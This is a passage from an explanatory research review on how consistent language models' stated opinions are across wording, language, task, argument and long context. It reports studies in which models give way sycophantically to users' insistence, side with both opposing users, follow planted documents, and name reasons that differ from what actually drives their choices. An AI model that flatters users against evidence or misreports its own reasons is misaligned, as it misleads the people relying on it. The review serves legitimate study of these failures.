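Here "agreement" is the chance that two sampled answers take the same side, and Var(p) is the variance of p across wordings. If p is 0.93 under every wording, two answers disagree 13 percent of the time whether or not the wording changes, so the difference in agreement is zero. If p is 1 under 93 percent of wordings and 0 under the rest, answers to the same wording always agree, while answers to different wordings disagree 13 percent of the time. Sampling one answer per wording cannot distinguish these two models, even though only the second is sensitive to wording.

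Some of the reversed questions are also not true opposites. Alali and colleagues paired "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?" A model can answer yes to both without contradicting itself, so some of the changes in that column may not be inconsistencies.

### Changing the language

In Alali's study, translating questions changed models' stances more often than reversing the framing did. Among the seven models that could answer the translated questions, translation changed the stance in 30 of 126 cases, or 24 percent, compared with 9 percent for reversed framing. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because an issue that involved two languages counted as changed if the stance changed in either of them.

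Seven of the issues concerned countries with different languages. The models' stances on these issues reversed between the two languages in 36.7 percent of cases, usually to favour the country whose language was used in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece in the Aegean islands dispute when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. Alali and colleagues suggest that a prompt in Turkish gives more weight to what the model learned from Turkish texts, which more often take Turkey's side. They did not test this explanation, and they relied on machine translation, which may have altered some questions.

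*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* found large models relatively consistent across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Its topics included euthanasia and women's rights, on which speakers of a language don't share a national position as they often do on territorial disputes. This consistency would follow if a model's stance changes with language mainly where the texts in those languages disagree.

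Even the answers to a simple request can change with the language it is made in. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* asked 44 models to pick a word. In English, 41 percent of the answers were "serendipity". Across 44 languages, the default answer was different in most of them, such as the word for "peace" in Hebrew and Arabic and "cat" in Japanese and Polish. Picking a word is not an opinion, but someone who tested only English could easily have concluded that language models have a favourite word.

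### Bad questions or no settled view

Answers may seem unstable because of how they are measured. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make this case for language model benchmarks in general in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording came from rigid scoring, which rejected correct answers phrased in an unexpected way. The variation fell substantially when another language model judged the answers by their meaning.

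Some paraphrases also change the question. Alhetelah and Ahmad treat "Should governments eliminate tuition fees for university-level education?" as equivalent to "Do you support the idea of publicly funded college education for all citizens?", but someone could consistently favour public funding and still want students to pay a small fee. Language models make similar mistakes when they write the paraphrases. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol received an incomplete survey question without its answer options, misinterpreted it and wrote five paraphrases that did not fit the original options. When the prompt included the options, all five paraphrases fitted them.

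Whether a model states an opinion at all can also depend on whether the prompt pushes it to choose. The Political Compass Test has no neutral option, and 10 of the 12 earlier articles that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used prompts meant to make the model choose a side. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, none of their ten models gave a usable answer to every statement. Mistral 7B gave the most, answering 76 percent, while three of the four GPT versions gave none and the fourth gave one. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 percent and argued for both sides in 63 percent.

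The researchers then tried increasingly forceful instructions, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Mistral always complied, the GPT-4 models almost never did, and the Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but not with threats. A model that hedges when it is free to but picks a side under pressure has not necessarily changed its view, and its forced answer does not show that it favours that side by default. An undecided person may likewise pick an answer because a form requires one.

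The multiple-choice format seems to account for some of the instability in models' answers, but not all of it. Röttger and colleagues asked Mistral and GPT-3.5 for free-text opinions on each statement, as if for a blog post, a podcast or another setting, again using ten versions of the prompt. GPT-4 classified the answers, matching human judgments almost perfectly on a sample of 200. Compared with multiple choice, the number of statements with contradictory answers fell from 14 to 10 for Mistral and from 23 to 13 for GPT-3.5.

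Even that improvement may be partly an artefact, because 79 percent of the 200 sampled texts disagreed with the statement, and a model that disagrees with nearly everything will rarely contradict itself. By contrast, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* found that most models were somewhat less consistent in open answers than in multiple choice. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added free-text questions partly to avoid the bias that an agree/disagree format can introduce, but Falcon contradicted itself more often in free text.

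The two formats can also produce different opinions. For 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under most of the multiple-choice prompts and disagreed under most of the open ones. Mistral did the same for 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement. Röttger and colleagues report that the open answers were generally more right-wing and libertarian, but this may be weak evidence of the models' politics. Since every change was from agreement to disagreement, its political direction depended on which statements the test happened to word in a left-wing or authoritarian way.

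Comparing models with people is a better way to judge whether the questions are at fault, because a confusing statement should make people's answers unstable too. Faulty questions explain the larger models' inconsistency across paraphrases reasonably well, since these models were about as consistent as people. They explain the negation results much less well, because the students in Ceron's study answered the same 50 statements and reversed their answers far more reliably than any of the models when a statement was negated. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also cites earlier work in which language models reacted to changes of wording that did not affect people's answers.

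Instability on one question is also weak evidence of instability on another. Röttger and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer to some statements under every prompt, while its answers to others varied widely. They recommend limiting claims to the setting tested. By that standard, a researcher who tested ten English wordings with forced yes/no answers can report that the model supported compulsory voting under those conditions, but would need further tests before saying that it supports compulsory voting in general.

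## Whether a model's opinions fit together and match its choices

A set of opinions is *coherent* if the answers to related questions support one another, or at least do not conflict. A model has a *stated–revealed match* if its choices follow the views it states. Measuring either property requires comparing answers to different questions, so repeating one question is not enough under any decoding method.

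Suppose a model always says that voting should be compulsory, that a duty is compulsory only if there is a penalty for ignoring it, and that nobody should face a penalty for not voting. Each answer has a stance probability of 1, so greedy decoding, beam search and sampling all return it. But the three answers are inconsistent, because the first two require a penalty and the third rules it out. The model would also lack a stated–revealed match if a user asked it to choose between two election bills and it picked the one that keeps voting voluntary.

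### Mixed views across topics

One early way to measure coherence was to check whether a model sides with the same people on every topic. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared each model's answer probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. For a question with N ordered options, the alignment between a model and a group is

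1 − W / (N − 1)

W is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average number of steps along the scale that turns one set of answers into the other. If everyone in a group answers "A great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always picks the next option down, W is 1 and the alignment is 0.67. If the model always picks the opposite end, the alignment is 0.

Santurkar's team scored consistency by finding the group that each model matched best overall, then calculating the share of 23 topics on which that group was also the best match. They averaged the result over traits such as religion, income and ideology. The scores ranged from 0.39 for text-ada-001, a post-trained model, to 0.62 for ada, a base model. Even for the most consistent model, the best match on a topic differed from the overall best match more than a third of the time, on average. The paper calls the result "a patchwork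 of disparate opinions". For example, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and 003 were liberal in general but closer to conservatives on religion.

The patchwork may be less pronounced than these scores suggest, because the closest group was often only slightly closer than the next. For text-davinci-003, the average alignment was 0.721 with liberals, 0.711 with very liberal people and 0.705 with moderates. A difference of about 0.01 on one topic could change the closest group. Someone can also be liberal on guns and conservative on religion without contradiction, and Santurkar and colleagues note that individual people hold seemingly inconsistent beliefs too.

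Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compare models with real voters on this point. The current version of their study covers 43 models. They told each model to answer as a US voter and gave it 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans, on issues such as abortion, healthcare and policing. They scored conservative answers as +1 and liberal answers as −1, then calculated the variance. If a share q of a respondent's answers is conservative, the variance is

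4q(1 − q)

This variance is 0 when every answer falls on the same side and 1 when the answers split evenly. It averaged 0.60 for the models, 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.79 for the median voter. A respondent with those variances would give about 18, 19 and 27 percent of answers, respectively, on their less common side. By this measure, the models' survey opinions were about as uniform as those of committed Democrats and Republicans.

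Aldahoul and colleagues nevertheless argue that a moderate average can hide strongly partisan positions that cancel out. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. They found a similar pattern when they took users' questions from 883 real political conversations with ChatGPT, put them to other models, and had three more models judge all the answers. The net liberal lean was 6.3 percentage points for the original ChatGPT answers and 7.1 for Grok 4.1 Fast's. But 81 percent of the ChatGPT answers were neutral, while Grok's were 66 percent neutral, 20 percent liberal and 13 percent conservative. These shares are rough because the judges agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of 0.38.

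Positions cancel out more in some models than in others. On the voter survey, every model fell on the Democratic side overall. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, while only about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Most models therefore had a clear lean with a few exceptions.

Random sampling probably did not cause the mixture, because the models ran at temperature zero and repeated their answers almost perfectly, with a median Fleiss' kappa above 0.95. A model can give nearly the same answers each time and still combine positions that few voters would combine.

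The models were less uniform when they voted on bills from Congress and on Supreme Court cases. Aldahoul and colleagues used variance to measure how often a model switched between the two parties' majority positions. The median was 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for court cases. On a similar measure of loyalty to their own side, real legislators scored 0.19 and real justices 0.30. The researchers describe the models as split about evenly in both settings, but only the votes on court cases were nearly even. For bills, a variance of 0.66 means that about 79 percent of votes fell on one side.

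The paper's explanation is that the text of a bill or case seldom makes clear which side is liberal and which is conservative. If so, the models may give uniform survey answers partly because they recognise which answer belongs to each party. A model that applied the same principles throughout might vote more consistently even without party cues, although many court cases depend on technical points of law.

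Post-training seems to make a model's opinions more uniform. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, at least as varied as the median voter's, while the post-trained models' answers were as uniform as those of strong partisans. But variance can also fall because a model leans further to one side. A model that always picked the liberal option would have a variance of 0, even if its answers were otherwise unrelated.

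### Fitting one ranking to many choices

Coherence can also mean that a model ranks outcomes consistently, regardless of which party would agree with the ranking. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact. They asked which of two outcomes a model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

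They call preferences coherent if they are *complete*, meaning that the model prefers one outcome or is indifferent for every pair, and *transitive*, meaning that a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Coherent preferences can be summed up by a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Because real answers vary, the researchers treated each outcome's utility as a random quantity with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

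P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50 percent and a large positive difference into a probability near 100 percent.

Suppose a model compares three reforms: compulsory voting, a public holiday on election day, and a voting age of 16. It prefers compulsory voting to the holiday 76 percent of the time, and the holiday to the lower voting age 76 percent of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the square root of the sum of two variances is 1, and 76 percent corresponds to a difference in μ of 0.7. The utilities could then be 1.4 for compulsory voting, 0.7 for the holiday and 0 for the lower voting age. The fit has not yet used the comparison between compulsory voting and the lower voting age. These utilities predict that the model will prefer compulsory voting 92 percent of the time, since Φ(1.4)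 is 0.92.

If the model does so about 92 percent of the time, one ranking explains all three comparisons. If it instead prefers the lower voting age 76 percent of the time, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of utilities can reproduce them. With equal variances, the best fit gives all three reforms the same utility and predicts an even split for every pair. The quality of the fit over many pairs therefore measures coherence.

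Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved with model scale. Cycles appeared in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25 percent of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles.

Ranking options by any fixed score, such as the length of their descriptions, never produces a cycle, so a low rate of cycles does not by itself show that a model has values. The paper's test with lotteries is more demanding. An expected-utility maximiser would give a lottery with equal chances of $100 and nothing a utility halfway between those of the two outcomes. A preference for long descriptions would not produce that result. The larger models came closer to expected-utility behaviour, including for uncertain events whose probabilities the prompt did not give.

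The researchers also compared these utilities with answers to open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the ranking holds for more than "A" or "B" answers. Still, naming a painting has no consequences, and the paper describes its main method as eliciting stated preferences.

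Some rankings also conflicted with what the models would say directly. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although they write that the same model may deny such a preference if someone asks outright. They obtained such *exchange rates* by fitting a curve to each good, a ln N + b, where N is the quantity. If two goods have the same a, the quantities with equal utility satisfy

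N₁ / N₂ = exp( (b₂ − b₁) / a )

An exchange rate of ten to one corresponds to a gap of 2.3a between the two values of b, and changing that gap by only 0.7a doubles or halves the rate. Exchange rates can therefore vary a lot even when the ranking is quite stable.

### When the task changes

*Utility Engineering* tested preferences under changes such as translation, capitalisation and unrelated text before the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether preferences also survive a change in the task. They collected over 1.2 million pairwise choices from five models. A model made each choice either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. It could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering "A" or "B".

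One experiment compared pairs of countries on six traits, including which had better "vibes", more beautiful people or a higher life expectancy. It used 15 countries and 20 repeats. Changing the task, meaning the kind of text the model was writing, led to statistically significant differences in the choices in 37 percent of comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was also 37 percent, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing the question and 5 percent for changing the temperature. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 5 percent of comparisons would show a difference by chance. Temperature therefore had little or no detectable effect on these preferences, while the task had a large one.

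In the other experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes in domains such as human life, money, animal welfare and AI agency. The researchers fitted a separate utility function for each task. The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But an outcome's rank changed significantly in 21.9 percent of comparisons between tasks, and 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of tasks. The second figure is higher partly because each outcome was compared across ten pairs of tasks. The correlation could still be high because the average move was only 2.5 places out of 50.

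| Model | Significant rank changes | Outcomes that changed at least once | Average move in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% | 44% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.4% | 70% | 3.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6% | 60% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0% | 70% | 2.6 |

Trhlik and colleagues call Claude the most sensitive to context and Llama 8B the least, but outcomes moved about as far in Llama's rankings as in Claude's. Fewer of Llama's changes were significant, possibly because noisier answers made real changes harder to detect. With only five models, the results don't show that sensitivity to context grows with ability.

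Small shifts can matter when they change which of two outcomes ranks higher. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and none in the other three settings. Rankings within the human-life domain were among the least stable, while those of world events, such as a nuclear war or a cure for Alzheimer's disease, were among the most stable.

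For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. Trhlik and colleagues define the rate as the ratio of two fitted utilities, with "no change" set to zero. Mazeika and colleagues instead compare quantities on fitted curves, so the 2.47 figure does not directly measure how much their ratio of American to Japanese lives would shift. A ratio can become very large when its denominator is close to zero, which may explain why, in the average model, the exchange rates for the most variable 5 percent of pairs shifted by a factor of 38 or more.

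The preferences that changed may also not be the model's own. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what a Reddit user would say, just as a speechwriter would choose different arguments for different clients. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wanted. They tested only English prompts and left out legal, medical and research writing. Still, their results suggest that a utility function measured without a task may not predict what the model will choose while doing one. For example, a model could prefer compulsory voting in a questionnaire but support voluntary voting in a news article, even if its preferences were coherent within each setting.

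### Probable answers that lack support

A model may give two statements the same probability even though one fits much better with the rest of what it accepts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) illustrates this with "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". If the model also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

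They define the stability of a belief P as the share of other statements that leave it standing:

γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x)

x is any other statement the model does not disbelieve, including those on which it has no settled view. Pr(P | x) is the probability that P is true given x, and t is the threshold for belief. Suppose there are ten such statements, and the Paris and Oslo claims each have a probability of 0.95. If the Paris claim stays above the threshold given each of the ten, its stability is 1, and if the Oslo claim falls below the threshold given three of them, its stability is 0.7.

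The probabilities come from a probe trained to tell, from a network's internal activity, whether the network treats a statement as true, false or neither. To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers applied a similar probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". For each model and subject, they set t to the lowest probability of truth among the statements the probe classed as beliefs. They tested 12 post-trained models on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

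A belief's own probability explained a median of 46 percent of the variation in stability for cities, 39 percent for medicines and 47 percent for words. Some of the unexplained variation must be measurement error, but the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability in different models, with median correlations between models of 0.23 to 0.31. Dies and colleagues point out that this pattern could also come from the statements or the probing method, which were the same for all the models.

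They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model on each belief three times, as a user who disagreed might. Support for the less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, and entirely below zero in one. Stability therefore seems to help predict later behaviour beyond what probability alone predicts, though the effect is uncertain for most individual models.

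These values estimate how strongly the network represents a statement as true, so they are not stance probabilities. A high stance probability also doesn't show that the model's other opinions support the stance. If "Yes, voting should be compulsory" had a probability of 0.98, greedy decoding and beam search would both return it, even if the model also said elsewhere that the state should never punish people for not voting. The agreement between the two methods cannot reveal this conflict, because neither method checks one answer against the other.

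The test used only factual statements, so its numbers can't be assumed to hold for opinions. Even among facts, average stability was 0.88 for cities but 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words, and these values change with the method used to estimate conditional probabilities. High stability also doesn't guarantee good judgment, since a false belief that survived all contrary evidence would be very stable.

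### The reason a model gives and the reason that fits its choices

A model's stated priorities can also differ from those that best explain its choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* measures this by having a model choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high. For policies, these were effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. Neither option was better on all four, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

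The researchers used four model families, each with and without extended reasoning. They fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems for each theme and tested it on 100 others:

log-odds(choosing A) = β₀ + Σ βᶠdᶠ, over the four attributes f

The difference dᶠ is how many levels better policy A is than policy B on attribute f, from −2 to 2, and βᶠ is the weight of that attribute in the model's past choices. The *driver* of a predicted choice is the attribute that contributes most to it. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for effectiveness and 0.8 for safety, and policy A is one level better on effectiveness and two levels better on safety. Effectiveness contributes 1.2 to the log-odds and safety contributes 1.6, so safety is the driver.

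The regression predicted 80.4 percent of choices on new problems, much better than chance and 11 percentage points better than a rule that weighted all four attributes equally. The models were therefore choosing systematically, but the attribute they named matched the driver only 61.0 percent of the time. Guessing would be right more than one time in four on this test, because at most three attributes can favour the chosen option.

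Part of the gap may come from the question, since a model that named effectiveness in the policy example could be correctly reporting the attribute it generally weighs most. Cases where two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice account for more of it. The named attribute differed from the one that contributed most to the model's actual choice in 42 percent of cases when the top two contributions were close, compared with 11 percent when the largest was well above the second. The models rarely named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their explanations were not arbitrary.

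Extended reasoning brought the stated reasons of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3 14B closer to the drivers of their choices in all three themes. For GPT-5-nano on software, the match rose from 37 to 55 percent. The match fell in every theme for Ministral 3 14B, but its results with and without reasoning came from different versions of the model, and the regression also predicted the reasoning version's choices less well.

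The researchers next tested 314 cases in which the driver differed from the attribute the model had named. They removed each of the two in turn from the description and asked the model to choose again. The choice changed in 59.2 percent of cases when they removed the driver, and in 36.0 percent when they removed the named attribute. The stated reason often had some influence, but past choices better predicted what would change the model's choice.

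The experiment used artificial problems with two options and compared choices with the reasons given for them. It did not test whether a model acts on its stated opinion of a policy. A closer test would record the model's view on compulsory voting, then have it choose between election bills that differ in turnout, cost and freedom to abstain as well as in whether voting is compulsory. If support for compulsory voting had almost no effect on those choices, the stated view would be a poor guide to what the model would do, even if the model repeated that view every time.

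## Whether stated opinions survive reflection, argument and new documents

A model's answers can favor compulsory voting under every wording of the question and still change when a user objects. The objection becomes part of the prompt, so sampling answers to the question alone doesn't show how the model will respond to the objection.

Rewording a question gives no reason to change an opinion, but an objection sometimes does, so the two also call for different standards. If a user points out that fines for not voting fall hardest on poor people, a model that then qualifies its support for compulsory voting has responded to a reason. A user who only insists that the model is wrong has added no new information about voting.

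*Sycophancy* means changing an answer to please the user, whereas persuasion means changing it because of reasons or evidence. More resistance to changing answers is not always better, because a model that never changed them would avoid sycophancy but also ignore good arguments.

### When an answer should change

For factual questions, Bayes' rule sets a standard for how far an objection should move a model:

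odds of being wrong after = odds before × P(objection | wrong) / P(objection | right)

If users object to 60 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones, an objection should triple the odds that the answer is wrong. A second, identical objection should add almost nothing, because a user who has objected once will probably object again whether the answer is right or wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which models moved further towards users' beliefs than Bayesian reasoning justifies. Nobody can calculate such odds for an opinion, which has no agreed right answer, but a new reason is still better grounds for changing an opinion than a repeated claim.

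Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models give way only to users. They asked factual multiple-choice questions, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. Four frontier models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user. The user had more influence than a neutral third party. But it made little difference whether the model expected the user or only an independent grader to see its answer, which suggests that the models followed the user more because they gave the user's claim too much weight than because they were trying to please.

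A model that rarely gives way to users may be stubborn. When a user suggested a different answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27 and 98 percent. Half of the suggestions were correct, so even if Opus had accepted only correct ones from the trustworthy source, it would have missed nearly half of them. Although Sonnet gave way much more often, it also distinguished more sharply between the user and the trustworthy source. Its odds of adopting a suggestion were about 14 times as high when the suggestion came from the trustworthy source, while Opus's were only 1.4 times as high.

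### Thinking longer before answering

*Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give steadier opinions when they think before answering. It covered ten models and 20 topics, including free speech and surrogacy. The models answered directly, after writing out their reasoning, or after also reviewing that reasoning and reconsidering. Each model answered every question five times at its default settings.

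The researchers placed answers on a scale from −1 to 1 and defined reliability as 1 minus half the average difference between repeated answers. Reliability was lower with self-reflection than with direct answers in nine models and the same in DeepSeek 3. It fell from 0.99 to 0.93 in Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.92 to 0.82 in Llama 3.2 3B. This is probably because the reasoning itself varies from run to run, as Kour and colleagues also suggest.

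The second measure, topical consistency, compares answers to different questions on the same topic. It is 1 minus the standard deviation of the average answers to those questions. Self-reflection raised it in nine of the ten models, but the average increase across all ten was only about 0.04.

Even this small gain may be partly an artefact, because random answers can raise the score. Suppose a model always takes one extreme on half of a topic's questions and the other extreme on the rest. Its average answers are 1 and −1, and its topical consistency is 0. If it starts giving the opposite answer at random a quarter of the time, the averages become 0.5 and −0.5, and its topical consistency rises to 0.5 even though its answers are less reliable.

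### Insistence without reasons

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight current models respond to insistence with reasoning switched off. After the model's first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular answer for three turns. The model endorsed the user's answer at the end of 1.3 percent of conversations about easily checked facts, 13.1 percent of those about contested policies and 77.0 percent of those about personal choices. These figures exclude conversations in which the model had endorsed that answer from the start.

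Fallacies and emotional appeals were no more effective than repetition. Across all tasks, the models endorsed the user's claim in 15.0 percent of conversations when the user only repeated it, 12.9 percent when the user added a fallacy and 13.2 percent when the user added an emotional appeal. Of the endorsements present at the end, 84 percent had first appeared after the first push, so a user who gets no endorsement at that point will seldom get one by insisting.

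A model that resists a user's view may not have a firm opinion of its own, because it can resist both sides equally by never taking one. On contested policies, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's stance in 0.4 percent of conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 51.4 percent. The researchers attribute such differences to training for neutrality. Giving way is sometimes appropriate, since a user is entitled to make a personal choice that the model did not suggest.

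The researchers also ran two of the models at maximum reasoning effort. Neither model accepted a wrong answer to any logic puzzle or system of equations, though both sometimes had without reasoning. On personal choices, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement rate fell from 44 to 25 percent, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at around 90 percent. Reasoning seems to help reliably when a model can check the user's claim, which it usually can't do with an opinion.

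### Arguments for and against

*PReSS* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) used arguments to test 12 chat models on 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test, such as the claim that charity is a better way than social security to help disadvantaged people. At temperature zero, each model gave free-form responses to each statement alone, to the statement with a supporting argument, and to a negated version with a counter-argument. Another language model wrote the arguments as rhetorical questions. The researchers created the right-leaning models by fine-tuning left-leaning ones on partisan examples.

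A stance counted as stable if neither argument changed it. The researchers classed each stance as left or right based on the model's answer to the statement alone.

| Class of stance | Left-leaning models | Right-leaning models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable left | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Unstable left | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Stable right | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Unstable right | 17.1% | 21.1% |

The left-leaning models held stable stances in 48 percent of cases, and the right-leaning models in 58 percent. A model's overall lean did not reliably predict its position on individual topics. Left-leaning models took a right-wing position on 27.6 percent of topics.

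The arguments may not have caused all of this instability. The counter-argument prompts also negated the statement and used rhetorical questions designed to compel agreement. A model that tends to agree with any statement it is given would therefore appear to change its opinion, even if the argument had no effect.

The stances that changed were often ones on which the model's sampled answers already disagreed. Kabir and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each statement and tested whether semantic entropy, the spread of those answers over different meanings, could identify the unstable stances. The best AUROC for any model was 0.78, which means that if one unstable and one stable stance were picked at random, the unstable one would have the higher entropy about 78% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

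Such a link would be expected if an argument shifts the odds of a stance. Suppose a counter-argument divides the odds of Yes by four. A 0.55 probability of Yes falls to 0.23, and greedy decoding switches to No if each stance has a single opening word. A 0.99 probability falls only to 0.96, and the answer stays Yes. The spread of sampled answers gives some indication of which stance would change, but agreement between greedy and beam decoding can't distinguish the two cases.

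Stability was also somewhat related to how a stance responded to training. When the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models towards right-wing views, about 58 percent of unstable left stances became stable right ones. Stable left stances switched much less often. Still, Llama 2 7B went from a stable stance on one side to a stable stance on the other for 31.6 percent of topics.

### Users who argue for several turns

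Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested 13 assistants on 38 topics, with prompts in Brazilian Portuguese. Claude Opus 4.6 played the user for five turns, supporting a claim, opposing it or being undecided. Depending on the version of the test, the user either kept asking for the assistant's opinion or debated the topic without ever asking for it.

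The researchers classed an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up siding with both a user who supported a position and a user who opposed it. The median rate of sycophancy was 50 percent when the user asked for an opinion and 79 percent when the user debated. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 34 to 95 percent, but Kimi K2's fell from 32 to 24 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed below 8 percent in both cases.

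"Sycophantic" may be too strong a word for many of these cases. Each conversation included only one side's arguments, and someone with no settled view might reasonably agree more with the supporter in one and the opponent in another. Conversations about vaccines, climate change and evolution provide better evidence of excessive deference, because some assistants also agreed with users who argued against the scientific consensus.

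### Documents without a user's opinion

*MillStone* avoids much of this ambiguity by leaving the user's view out of the prompt. It asks neutral questions about 107 disputed issues from an Encyclopaedia Britannica website and adds human-written arguments from the same site. The arguments either all favour one side, favour it by three to one, or are balanced. Of the nine models tested, five answered questions on all 107 issues, and the other four answered only on ten issues on which the first five had disagreed.

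For each issue, the benchmark calculates an "open-mindedness" score:

score = (100/9) × Σ w꜀ |p꜀ − p₀|, over every set of documents c that reverses the majority stance

Here p₀ is the share of "pro" answers without documents, and p꜀ is the share with them. The weight w꜀ is 1 for one-sided documents, 2 for a three-to-one majority and 3 for a balanced set.

On all 107 issues, Claude Opus 4 moved most, with an average score of 7.1, and Llama 3.1 405B moved least, with 5.2. On the ten divisive issues, Grok 3 moved most, with 10.6, followed by GPT-4o mini with 9.4, and Grok 3 mini moved least, with 5.7.

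These scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, but even a low score can reflect a large effect. A model that began fully in favour and always followed the majority of the documents would score only 33 if balanced documents left it in favour. Without documents, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when all the documents favoured it, and opposed removal 97 percent of the time when they all argued against it.

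A single opposing document could change a model's answers by more than its share of the documents would suggest. Llama 3.1 405B always criticised the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, when all the documents did, but only 6.7 percent of its answers were critical when one of four documents defended the law. Documents could also affect whether a model took a side. Claude Opus 4 refused to take one in 83 percent of its answers on gun control when the prompt contained no arguments, but it never refused when the prompt included them, even if they were balanced.

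A model whose answer follows the documents it is given may be reporting what they support, since people often supply documents to get an answer based on them. To distinguish this from a change of opinion, a researcher could ask the model for its own view in one run and for the view the documents best support in another.

In other experiments, researchers asked models for their positions again after a long task. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. Grok 4 then changed its answers on 27.2 percent of political questions, and GPT-5 on 13.5 percent. Random sampling probably explains little of GPT-5's change, because GPT-5 switched sides on only 1.7 percent of the same questions after doing its own web research.

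GPT-5 changed far more after a ten-round debate with another model, switching sides on 54.7 percent of moral dilemmas and safety questions. That figure is weak evidence about opinions in general, because Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which the two models disagreed. In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9 percent of its stated positions after debates, but 40.0 percent of its chosen actions. In longer persuasion attempts, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing. A model may therefore act differently after a long conversation even if it still states the same opinion.

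### Where conversations between models end up

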